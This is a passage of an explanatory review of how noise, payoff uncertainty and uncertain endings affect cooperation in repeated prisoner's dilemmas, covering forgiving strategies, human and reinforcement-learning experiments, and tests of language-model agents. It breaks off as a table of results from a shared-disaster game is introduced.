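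Generous tit-for-tat avoids this because it forgives at random, with probability q, so a partner cannot know which defections will go unpunished. Molander concluded that some unconditional generosity repairs tit-for-tat without exposing the player to exploitation. To see how much is safe, take a game so long that later points count as much as present ones. A partner that always cooperates earns R per round. If it always defects, it earns T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't, so defecting brings no gain as long as

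qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P) = 1/2.

A more careful partner would defect once, cooperate in the next round to make peace, and then defect again. Over each pair of rounds it earns T, followed by R if the agent forgives and S if it retaliates. This does no better than cooperating twice as long as

T + qR + (1 − q)S ≤ 2R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3.

Generous tit-for-tat reacts only to the partner's last move, so there are no better plans to check. The highest safe level of generosity is the smaller of the two limits:

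q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)} = 1/3.

At this level, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before one of the agents cooperates instead of retaliating. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, two generous agents average 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat agents.

The safe level of forgiveness is lower when the game may end soon, because a partner cares less about retaliation for defecting. The tighter limit becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)), which is 1/6 at δ = 0.8 and zero at δ = 2/3. Bad news about the supplier therefore makes defection more tempting and also reduces how often the purchasing agents can safely forgive each other's mistakes.

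"Safe" here means only that a partner cannot gain by defecting instead of cooperating. A partner that defects anyway still benefits from the agent's forgiveness. Against a constant defector, an agent with q = 1/3 averages 0.67 points instead of the 1 it would earn by always retaliating, and the defector averages 2.33 instead of 1. *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise* (Timmermans, 2021) describes the same trade-off: the strategies that do best under noise when everyone uses them are generally the most forgiving, but also easier to exploit. Changing the payoffs to reward cooperation more made it easier to find strategies that were both forgiving and stable.

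How much this matters depends on the other players. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied strategies that enforce a linear relationship between the two players' scores. The generous ones forgive defectors, yet they came to dominate evolving populations. Knight and colleagues added a set of these and other strategies to Axelrod's original field and ran the tournament without noise. One of the generous strategies came first, and generous tit-for-tat came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat. In both settings, forgiving players often met other cooperators and saved more points by restoring cooperation than they lost to a few defectors. In the noisy rerun of the original tournament, by contrast, the winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, slightly less than the average program.

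### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift recovers from errors without forgiveness because each player responds to its own payoff. In the table, A earns 5 from its accidental defection and repeats the move, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and they cooperate again two rounds after the error. The round of mutual defection makes the loss from each error fairly large, at 5 points in total for the pair, compared with an average of 3 under generous tit-for-tat.

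Win-stay lose-shift loses more against constant defectors. It keeps switching, so it cooperates every other round and averages half a point per round. The defector alternates between earning 5 points and 1 point, as it does against Forgiver, so if there is any chance that the game will end, defecting earns more than cooperating.

This weakness depends on the payoffs. Geng and colleagues studied learning programs that could see the last round's moves, in a game where cooperating took a fixed amount c from a player's payoff and added a fixed amount b to the partner's. Win-stay lose-shift was stable if the programs weighted the next round's reward by more than c/(b − c), while grim trigger needed a weight above only c/b. With c = 1 and b = 3, the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3. In the notation used here, the condition for win-stay lose-shift is δ > (T − R)/(R − P). With the standard payoffs the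 right-hand side is 1, so no game with a chance of ending meets the condition. Where the condition held, the programs reliably learned win-stay lose-shift in simulations, even though they were making random exploratory moves. Grim trigger was less robust to such moves.

These differences help explain why researchers have disagreed about the strategy. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat*, called it Pavlov and reported that it was unexpectedly successful in evolutionary simulations. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded from tournaments, simulations and theory that Pavlov "is not robust". It does well in a population where most players already use it, but badly among defectors.

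The order of moves also matters. Zagorsky and colleagues found that when players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, the cooperative outcome under noise is an alliance of several strategies, of which Forgiver is the most common. But populations could also settle on always defecting or on grim trigger.

### Contrition

Contrite tit-for-tat relies on the player that defected by mistake to end the retaliation, rather than on the victim, as generous tit-for-tat does. Each player starts in good standing, loses it by defecting without justification, and regains it by cooperating. Defection is justified only when the player is in good standing and its partner is in bad standing.

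After A's faulty order, A is in bad standing and B is not. In the next round, B defects and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates. A does not retaliate for its loss, so both agents are in good standing again and resume cooperation. A has earned 5 and then 0, B has earned 0 and then 5, and the pair has lost only 2 points to the error. A constant defector gains nothing from contrition, because it never regains its good standing.

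Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat is highly effective when the other players have not adapted to noise. When the other players have adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restores cooperation faster and without the risk of exploitation.

Contrition works only if the prompt lists the moves actually played, so that A can see its own error. The last round alone is not enough, because A could not tell whether its defection was an error or a justified response to an earlier move. The program that runs the agents could solve this by tracking each agent's standing and including it in the prompt.

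Yi and colleagues looked for a rule that needs no record of standing. They searched all 65,536 deterministic strategies that use the last two rounds for those that restore cooperation after an error, resist repeated exploitation, and exploit partners that always cooperate. They added the last requirement because unconditional cooperators can otherwise spread through a population and make it vulnerable to defectors. Only four strategies qualified, and they chose between them by considering what happens when both players err at once. The chosen rule plays tit-for-tat until it makes an error, then does the opposite of the partner's last move until cooperation returns or the partner has defected against it twice in a row. When one of two agents using this rule errs, both defect in the next round, only the other agent defects in the round after that, and then both cooperate again. In a simulation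 with 1 per cent errors, the rule took over almost the whole population from 99.3 per cent of starting points, but its 16 competitors used only the last round.

Under this rule, an agent that defects by accident keeps defecting if its business partner doesn't retaliate. The same happens under win-stay lose-shift.

The table compares the remedies at the standard payoffs. It assumes that errors are rare and the game is long.

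| Rule | Points the pair loses per error | Agent's average against a constant defector | Defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No recovery without another error | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 3 on average | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule of Yi and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Contrite tit-for-tat looks best in every column, but only if both agents agree on what happened. *The logic of contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) found that it is vulnerable to errors in perception. Suppose that A shows restraint but B wrongly believes that A stockpiled. B defects and considers this justified. A has done nothing wrong by its own account, so it puts B in bad standing and defects in the following round, just as B returns to cooperation. B sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates again. They alternate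 as two tit-for-tat players would, and neither accepts the other's defections as justified because each has a record in which the other defected first. Generous tit-for-tat would end the cycle because it can forgive a defection without knowing who was at fault.

### When there is too much noise to forgive

More noise can call for less forgiveness. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* examines players who deal with several partners at once and let their experience with one affect how they treat another. Without this crosstalk, strict tit-for-tat is the most robust strategy against a constant defector. As crosstalk increases, the most robust level of generosity first rises and then falls, while the highest level that can still resist a defector falls. This is probably because crosstalk already weakens the link between how a player behaves and how others treat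 it, and extra forgiveness weakens it further.

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, found a sharp limit of this kind. They let strategies evolve on a grid of 1,024 players with the standard payoffs, using the same five probabilities of cooperating that Pal and colleagues measured in language models. When mutations were rare and players stayed in place for a long time, a cooperative strategy evolved that cooperated 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and forgave a partner's defection 23 per cent of the time. Above a critical mutation rate, the population switched to defection. Mutation made it harder to predict how a neighbour would play, and faster turnover had a similar effect because it left players less time to learn about one another. Players that remembered two rounds instead of one kept cooperating at higher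 mutation rates. The noise in this model is uncertainty about who the partner is, rather than errors in single moves. A purchasing agent that expects its supplier's other customers to change often may therefore have good reason to forgive less, even if every order arrives as intended.

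## What has noise done to cooperation among people and learning programs?

People in experiments respond to payoff noise, even though in theory it should not affect cooperation if players see each other's moves, learn their payoffs only afterwards and care only about average earnings.

### Random payoffs and slower learning

In *The Speed of Learning in Noisy Games* (Bereby-Meyer and Roth, 2006), 198 people played 20 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of ten rounds each, with a new partner for each game. Everyone knew the length and saw both moves after every round. Some players earned fixed amounts: 17.5 cents for defecting on a cooperator, 10.5 for mutual cooperation, 7.5 for mutual defection and 0.5 for cooperating with a defector. For others, the average payoffs were the same, but the numbers were percentage chances of winning a dollar, so two cooperators each had a separate 10.5 per cent chance.

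With fixed payoffs, the share of players who cooperated in the opening round rose from 61 per cent in the first game to 93 per cent in the last. With random payoffs, it rose only from 40 to 48 per cent, not a significant change. A control group earned fixed amounts but also saw the results of lotteries that did not affect their pay. Their cooperation rose from 61 to 92 per cent, so seeing random events did not in itself reduce cooperation.

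Players' own luck affected whether they kept cooperating. After a round of mutual cooperation, those who won the lottery cooperated again 83 per cent of the time, and those who lost did so 68 per cent of the time. In the control group the figures were 87 and 85 per cent. Since almost nine in ten cooperators lost, these rates average about 70 per cent with random payoffs and 85 per cent in the control group. If partners choose independently, both cooperate again about 48 per cent of the time with random payoffs, compared with 73 per cent in the control group. Envy does not explain this, because players who lost while their partner won were almost as likely to cooperate again as players in pairs where both won.

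Bereby-Meyer and Roth attribute the result to partial reinforcement. Psychologists have long known that people learn more slowly when an action is rewarded only some of the time. Slow learning is especially harmful in a repeated game because a player gains little by cooperating with a partner who hasn't yet learned to cooperate.

This explanation predicts that random payoffs will have the opposite effect in one-off games, where players learn to defect. Bereby-Meyer and Roth tested this with another 172 people, who changed partners after every round for 200 rounds. Cooperation fell to about 10 per cent within 20 rounds when payoffs were fixed, but took 180 rounds to fall that far when they were random. If people had disliked cooperating for an uncertain reward, random payoffs would have reduced cooperation here too.

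Slow learning cannot explain the whole gap in the repeated games, however. Players facing random payoffs already cooperated less in the first round, before they had any experience to learn from. The gap in later games remains among sessions that started at 50 per cent cooperation, but there were only three of these, two with fixed payoffs and one with random payoffs.

### Getting away with it

Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, found a larger drop in cooperation in a game about protection against shared losses. The players were like two neighbours who each decide whether to install sprinklers when a fire in one flat will spread to the other. Each player could give up 12 points for protection. In the version without chance, both players lost 10 points if one of them went unprotected and 16 if both did.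 A player with a protected partner therefore lost less by going unprotected (10 points instead of 12), but both lost less if both were protected than if neither was.

In the random version, each unprotected player might cause a loss to both players. With a 40 per cent chance of a 25-point loss, the average payoffs were the same as in the version without chance. Each of the 520 subjects was assigned to one version. They bought protection 57 per cent of the time without chance but only 27 per cent of the time in this matched version, even though they could see their partner's choices.

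Making losses rarer but bigger did not increase cooperation. With a 20 per cent chance of a 50-point loss, people bought protection 25 per cent of the time, even though two unprotected players now lost more on average. With a 60 per cent chance of a 19-point loss, people bought it 38 per cent of the time. Part of that increase may reflect the payoffs, because going unprotected when one's partner was protected now saved only 0.6 points on average instead of 2.

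When people had gone without protection beside a protected partner, their odds of buying it next time were 67 per cent higher if they had suffered a loss than if they had escaped one. When the chance of a loss is 20 per cent, they escape four times out of five, so they rarely get the experience that would change their behaviour. A preference for gambling over the certain 12-point cost of protection could also explain some of the drop. Bereby-Meyer and Roth's one-off games are therefore better evidence that noise affects learning.

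Another group in Kunreuther and colleagues' experiment saw losses but not their partner's choices. They bought protection 35 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent across all the random games with visible choices. The difference was not statistically clear, although the danger of false alarms suggests that they should have cooperated less than players who saw everything. They did respond less to each other. A partner's purchase multiplied a player's odds of buying protection next time by 3.9 in games without chance and by 2.4 in games with chance and visible choices, but it made almost no difference when players could only infer it from the losses. Hiding the choices may have done little further damage because random losses had already left few cooperating pairs to break up.

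### How people handle execution errors

People cope better with random mistakes in moves, at least when they know mistakes happen. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) studied 384 people playing prisoner's dilemmas that continued after each round with probability 7/8. In the main comparison of error rates, a player who cooperated lost 2 points and the partner gained 8. The computer reversed some moves at random. Players knew the error rate and learned when their own move had been reversed, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. The table covers the last four games of each session.

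| Chance of an error in each move | Overall cooperation | Cooperated again after a partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after switching to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

At the lower error rate, an eight-round game contains one error on average. Players were much more patient than people in games without errors, and overall cooperation did not fall. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed a partner's first defection to chance. At the higher error rate, cooperation fell, and the estimated share of players who always defected rose from 5 to 23 per cent.

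Few players used tit-for-tat, and Fudenberg and colleagues found no sign of win-stay lose-shift, even in the treatment where it was an equilibrium. At the lower error rate, the most common strategies retaliated only after two or three defections in a row. Hardly anyone defected every other round to exploit the version that waited for two defections. The leniency that worked in this group might fail against partners that search for such weaknesses.

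Even with one move in eight going wrong, people cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was larger. They cooperated 32 per cent of the time when the benefit was so small that always defecting was the only equilibrium, and between 49 and 61 per cent of the time in the three treatments with larger benefits.

Players in the lottery experiment also knew the odds, yet a losing ticket made them less cooperative. Knowing that chance plays a part therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible response to it. Fudenberg and colleagues' players could blame chance for a partner's defection, but the lottery players had seen their partner cooperate, so there was no defection to excuse.

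### Uncertainty about a shared limit

Suppose the purchasing agents' supplier will shut down if total orders exceed some limit. If both firms know the limit, each can tell when ordering less would prevent the shutdown. If neither knows it, ordering slightly less only slightly lowers the risk, and each firm may prefer to let the other cut back.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, and each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer chips than a threshold. The students first proposed a group target and pledged how many chips they would buy, but neither was binding.

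| What the students knew | Average chips bought by the group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 150, loss of €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold of 150, loss between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss of €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Threshold between 100 and 200, loss between €10 and €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold halved contributions, while uncertainty about the loss did no harm. When a group is exactly at a known threshold of 150, a member who withholds a €1 chip saves €0.95 after giving up the €0.05 return, but triggers a €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, withholding the chip still saves €0.95 but raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which costs the member €0.15 on average. Each member then does better by withholding, even though the chip is worth €2 to the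 group.

The cheap chips alone can take the group only to 100, where protection starts, so a selfish player who expects no one to buy expensive chips would buy no chips at all. The students did buy chips, but 82 per cent of those for whom only the threshold was uncertain bought fewer than they had pledged, compared with 2 per cent of those who knew the threshold.

A little uncertainty need not have this effect. If the threshold could fall anywhere within a range of 15 chips, each expensive chip in that range would lower the buyer's expected loss by €1, enough to cover its price. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted this kind of sharp boundary between success and failure, and found that people's behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it. People also cooperate more when they face an uncertain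 threshold than when there is none, according to a review of such experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

Random shocks to a resource usually reduce cooperation as well. All but one of the studies cited in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* found this. In the exception, uncertainty increased cooperation when two groups interacted in a social dilemma. Some studies found that groups did better when they knew how likely each possible threshold was, while others found no significant difference.

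### Programs that cannot tell which game they are playing

Reinforcement learners are programs that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of them on public-goods games with a varying multiplier k. Each program had four coins to contribute or keep. The programs saw the multiplier with random noise added, so they could mistake a game that rewarded cooperation for one that punished it.

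A program that contributes its four coins gets 2k back, where k is the multiplier, so contributing changes its payoff by 2k − 4. This is −3, −2, −1 and +3 for multipliers of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3.5. The last game poses no dilemma, since each program does better by contributing, regardless of what the other does. Orzan and colleagues nevertheless found that uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation in games where cooperating was the best choice. The payoffs suggest that this happens because a program that can't distinguish the games at all loses 0.75 coins on average by contributing, if the four games are equally common. It will therefore learn to defect in all of them, including the one where defecting hurts it.

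Orzan and colleagues restored much of the cooperation with two additions. The first was a reputation system that marked a program as good if it cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. The system updated reputations only when the true multiplier was at least 1, so whoever ran it needed better information than the programs had. The second was a group of programs that always followed this norm, which brought the learners closer to the best behaviour in competitive games.

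The other addition was an internal reward. Each program's reward combined its actual payoff with the payoff it would have earned against a copy of itself. Against a copy, contributing changes its payoff by 4k − 4, which averages +2.5 coins over the same four games. If the payoff against a copy has enough weight, the program will therefore cooperate even when it cannot tell the games apart. But this changes what the program is trained to maximize, and it may contribute to partners that give nothing back.

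The same kind of confusion can help cooperation if the mix of games is different. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning*, where programs faced either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, noisy signals helped when both programs had them. Suppose the two games are equally likely, and defecting on a cooperator gains 2 points in the prisoner's dilemma but loses 3 in the stag hunt. A program that can't tell which game it is in then gains half a point on average by cooperating with a cooperator, so two such programs can sustain cooperation in both games.

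If only one program gets a clear signal of which game is being played, it can defect in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate in the stag hunt. Its partner, which can't tell the games apart, can't retaliate in the prisoner's dilemma without giving up the benefits of the stag hunt. In the same way, a purchasing agent that receives the supplier's forecasts could exploit one that doesn't.

Noisy signals don't reliably help, even when both programs have them. Programs with incomplete observations often needed to explore more and put less weight on future rewards to reach the better outcomes. In some environments, incomplete observation also made the programs cycle without ever settling on a stable way of playing.

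### How payoff noise can keep cooperators in a population

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, show that payoff noise can help cooperation even when it favours neither strategy on average. They model a large population in which each player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. A single random draw in each generation raises or lowers payoffs throughout the population. One player then copies another, and is more likely to copy one with a higher payoff.

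Let x be the share of cooperators, and let π_C and π_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors without noise. Let σ_C and σ_D measure how strongly the shared draw moves each payoff, and let s measure how strongly payoffs affect copying. The share of cooperators changes at the rate

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x)[π_C − π_D + (1/2 − x)(σ_C − σ_D)²].

Without the last term, this is the standard replicator equation, in which a strategy spreads if it earns more than the alternative. In a prisoner's dilemma π_C is always below π_D, so cooperators die out. The last term is positive when cooperators are in the minority and negative when they are in the majority, so noise favours whichever strategy is rarer.

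If 10 per cent of players cooperate and both strategies earn the same, the odds that a copied player is a cooperator are 1 to 9. A lucky draw that doubles these odds raises the chance of copying a cooperator to 18.2 per cent, while an unlucky draw that halves them lowers it to 5.3 per cent. The average is 11.7 per cent, so players copy cooperators more often than they would if they copied at random. When 90 per cent of players cooperate, the same effect makes players copy cooperators less often than they would at random.

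Noise matters only if it changes the gap between the payoffs for cooperating and defecting, because the squared factor is zero when both payoffs move equally. Adding the same random amount to every payoff therefore has no effect, however large the amount.

To see how much noise the result requires, take the standard payoffs and let the noise be proportional to each payoff, as Wang and colleagues do in their main example. If λ is the constant of proportionality in σ_C and σ_D, the bracket becomes

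(1 + x)[λ²(1/2 − x)(1 + x) − 1].

Shared noise can keep cooperators from dying out in a prisoner's dilemma, but it can't make them a majority. Rare cooperators can spread when λ² is above 2. At λ = 2 the population settles at about 31 per cent cooperators, and more noise moves that share towards one half.

The noise must also be very large when payoffs only weakly influence copying, because the equation multiplies noise by √s. At s = 0.1, the value used in Wang and colleagues' illustrations, λ² = 2 means the standard deviation of each payoff is about 4.5 times its average. For mutual cooperation, which pays 3 points on average, the standard deviation is about 13 points. Much less noise is enough when payoffs strongly influence copying.

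This mechanism doesn't depend on unpredictability. Players copy past success and don't look ahead, so a fixed alternation between equally good and bad generations would produce the same extra term. But the term appears only if the population changes slowly compared with the noise. If everyone copied at once, a good draw that doubled the odds and a bad draw that halved them would cancel out.

### What decides whether noise helps or harms

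The effect of noise depends largely on how the players would end up behaving without it. Random payoffs slowed learning in both of Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiments. The slower learning preserved cooperation when people were learning to defect and prevented it when they were learning to cooperate. Execution errors can also raise or lower payoffs. They lower the average payoff of two tit-for-tat players that start by cooperating. If the players start by defecting, errors raise their long-run average from 1 point to 2.25, because an accidental act of cooperation can end the mutual defection. Kunreuther and colleagues attribute a similar argument to the political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who showed that uncertainty about others' actions can lead distrustful but reciprocating players to start cooperating.

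Noise is most harmful when it weakens the link between a player's restraint and its result. Students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment kept cooperating when they didn't know how large the loss would be, because each could still see that missing the threshold would bring a loss. An uncertain threshold removed that link. Noise that hides which game is being played can help or harm, depending on whether cooperation is worthwhile on average across the possible games. If only one player can see clearly which game it is, the noise favours that player.

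None of these experiments compared random payoffs with payoffs that changed on a known schedule, so the harm they found could come from variation as well as from unpredictability. The results also may not apply directly to language-model agents, because people and reinforcement learners adjust over many games, whereas a language model with fixed parameters can react to a run of bad luck only if it appears in the prompt.

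## Do language-model agents respond to changing payoffs and uncertain endings?

Random changes in payoffs, or in the chance of another round, can weaken an agent's reason to cooperate only if the agent takes those quantities into account. Researchers have tested whether language models do this by varying the values between games. Some models ignore values that should affect their choices, and some react to irrelevant changes.

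### The chance of another round

Pal and colleagues asked each of five models 50 times for an opening move and 50 times for a move after each possible result of the previous round. Their first prompt mentioned only "several rounds". They then added a sentence giving the probability w that the interaction would end after each round, and set w to 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. As w rises, a player has less to lose by defecting, so it should forgive less and at some point stop cooperating.

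Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B each kept one strategy at every stopping probability w, with Claude using Forgiver and Llama using grim trigger. Llama had forgiven about a quarter of defections when the prompt said only that there would be several rounds, so it seems to have reacted to the mention of an ending but not to how likely the ending was. GPT-4o also changed its strategy once the prompt gave a stopping probability, but its later changes followed no clear trend. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 adapted in the expected direction. As w rose, Gemini cooperated less in the opening round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection.

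Although these two models adapted, neither played an equilibrium strategy at any of the four values of w, whereas Llama played one at all four. But the experiment tested w only up to 0.5, and grim trigger stops being an equilibrium only above that value, so the results can't show whether Llama would stop cooperating when it should.

Some departures from equilibrium also matter more than others. A partner that always defects against Forgiver earns 2/(1 + δ) more points over the whole game than one that cooperates. At w = 0.01, that is about 1 point in a game worth 300. At w = 0.5, where Claude still used Forgiver, it is 1.33 points in a game worth 6.

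*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared six models with people in an earlier experiment by Dal Bó. Four copies of each model played in rotating pairs, with T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. In some games, each round was followed by another with probability δ. With these payoffs, cooperation can be sustained in equilibrium only if δ is at least 35/65, or about 0.54, so it could be sustained at δ = 0.75 but not at δ = 0.5. Other games had a known length equal to the average length of the random ones.

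| Average length | People, random ending | Models, random ending | People, known ending | Models, known ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round (δ = 0) | 9.2% | 33.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| 2 rounds (δ = 0.5) | 27.4% | 38.4% | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| 4 rounds (δ = 0.75) | 37.6% | 37.8% | 21.4% | 24.0% |

When δ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, people cooperated more but the models did not, and no single model's cooperation rate rose by more than one percentage point. The models' average combines very different behavior. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in nearly every round with a random ending, whatever δ was, while DeepSeek-R1 almost never did. An agent can therefore be insensitive to the future whether it always cooperates or always defects.

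One model did almost stop cooperating when each round was likely to be the last. In the tournaments of *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, a population of 24 players contained two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten scripted strategies. Strategies that scored well gained copies over five phases. The prompts stated the chance that a match would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85, 77 and 2 per cent of its moves respectively, and GPT-4o mini in 88, 87 and 96 per cent. With the standard payoffs, only the 75 per cent chance of ending (δ = 0.25) is too high for cooperation to be worthwhile, so Gemini stopped cooperating as theory predicts. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase.

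GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate may have risen to 96 per cent more because the matches were short than because the model became more generous. Matches with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round last 1.3 rounds on average, so most of its moves were opening moves, made before any partner had defected. At all three ending probabilities, it cooperated at least 99 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and forgave between 15 and 19 per cent of defections. But when the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, it cooperated more often after exploiting a partner (56 per cent of the time, up from 33) and after mutual defection (16 per cent, up from 9), although a shorter future should make cooperation less likely.

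In a sample of the reasons the models gave for their moves, Gemini models mentioned the length of the game about 95 per cent of the time and OpenAI models 76 per cent. But an agent may mention the odds without using them. In one match, GPT-4o mini noted the 75 per cent chance of ending and then cooperated, saying this could build trust if the game went on. Each tournament ran only once, but two older models showed a similar contrast. When the chance of ending rose from 10 to 25 per cent, cooperation fell from 63 to 47 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and stayed at about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

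Yue and colleagues tested values of δ from 0.70 to 0.95, all above 1/3, the threshold at which cooperation could be worthwhile under their payoffs. Most models scored best at about 0.925, where their cooperation rates were also close to their highest. Above that value, longer games helped some models and hurt others.

Luck may account for part of this uneven pattern. Yue and colleagues printed ten matches between Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all at δ = 0.8. In five of them, DeepSeek opened with cooperation and both models then cooperated in every round. In the other five, it opened with a defection and the models never settled into cooperation. Because matches at the same δ can differ this much depending on the opening move, a difference between two values of δ means little unless each average covers many matches.

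### A known last round

Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other and themselves for ten rounds. When the models were told the game would last at least ten rounds, all of them cooperated throughout. When they were told it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round.

None of the models used backward induction, and four did not take even its first step, which is to defect in the last round. Defecting in that round earns more whatever the partner does, so an agent doesn't need to predict what its partner will do to see the gain. It made sense for GPT-5 to cooperate before the last round, because defecting only in round ten is the most profitable plan against a partner that cooperates until the end but would retaliate for an earlier defection.

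The models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment cooperated less when they knew the length of the game, but the size of the effect is suspicious. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a one-round game, yet the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt described it in terms of chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent. The models' gap between random and known endings was 17 percentage points with no future rounds and 14 points at four rounds. Among people, the gap was about one point with no future rounds and 16 points at four rounds. People seem to have responded to the prospect of future rounds, while the models probably responded to wording that suggested the game might continue.

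Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing random and predictable conditions with the same average. Models cooperated more when endings were random, as theory predicts, but the same happened when no future rounds were possible, so we can infer little from this result about how models handle unpredictability.

### The size of the payoffs

The models responded more to the gain from defecting. In another set of eleven experiments, Pal and colleagues set R = 10, S = 0, T = 10 + x and P = x, and raised x from 0 to 10. A player then always gains x by defecting, and the threshold for cooperation is δ = x/10. The prompt did not state δ, so cooperation should have become rarer as x grew, rather than ending at a particular x.

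Four of the five models became harsher. Gemini and GPT-4o moved from win-stay lose-shift to grim trigger, with Gemini also defecting in the opening round. GPT-5 moved from Forgiver almost to constant defection. Llama kept cooperating after mutual cooperation but became less likely to cooperate after mutual defection, though the decline was not steady. Claude used Forgiver for every x below 10. A constant defector averages 5 + x points a round against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 points from cooperating when x exceeds 5. Claude was therefore open to exploitation over nearly half the range.

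GPT-4o and Llama thus adjusted in broadly sensible ways when the payoffs changed, but not when w changed. One possible reason is that the prompt lists the points for defecting and cooperating side by side, while using w requires an agent to work out what future rounds are worth.

Multiplying every payoff by the same number should make no difference. If every payoff is ten times larger, the gain from defecting and the future loss both grow tenfold, so the threshold stays the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models, each playing against a copy of itself. The prompt described a criminal interrogation with penalties of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, 0 for defecting alone and 10 for cooperating alone. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten constants from 0.01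 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games of ten rounds in five languages.

All five models' cooperation rates varied by more than chance would explain. The difference between the highest and lowest rates was 8 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 64 points for Grok 4.20, which cooperated 27 per cent of the time at one scale and 91 per cent at another. The models' rates moved in different directions, so the average across all five varied by only 15 points. Most of the large changes came at the low end, where the penalties were fractions.

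Some of these results suggest that models misread the game. Each agent was also told to be either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen3 235B did so at every scale, by an average of 68 percentage points even at the larger ones. This could happen if a model treated the penalties as points to collect. Cooperating would then earn more points whatever the partner did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish agent would cooperate. The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this mistake easy because they listed penalties but asked agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues leave the cause open, and their design cannot separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written.

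Experiments on payoff noise need to guard against the same problem. The crisis in *Evolving Personalities in Chaos* multiplies every payoff by a factor below one. Agents that know the cut is temporary have less to gain by defecting now and as much to lose later, so cooperation should be easier. A model that defected more during the crisis might only be reacting to smaller numbers or decimal points. An experimenter could check by giving another group the reduced payoffs in every round.

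### A shared disaster at different levels of risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a group game that includes conditions in which cooperating can only lower a player's payoff. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool and then sees what the others contributed. If the pool reaches 120 units, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p. To split the target equally, each player would contribute 20 units, or 2 per round.

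Each player keeps 20 units if everyone contributes this fair share, and an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only when p is above 1/2. The equal split is also an equilibrium only when p is at least 1/2, because a player that withholds its whole share expects 40(1 − p) instead of 20. When p = 0, contributions are wasted because there is no risk to protect against.

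Each group consisted of six copies of one model and played ten games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 1. Huynh and colleagues then changed the prompt in several ways. For the results on the right of the table, they replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones and told each agent that only its own final cash payoff mattered. The entries are average contributions per player over the whole game.

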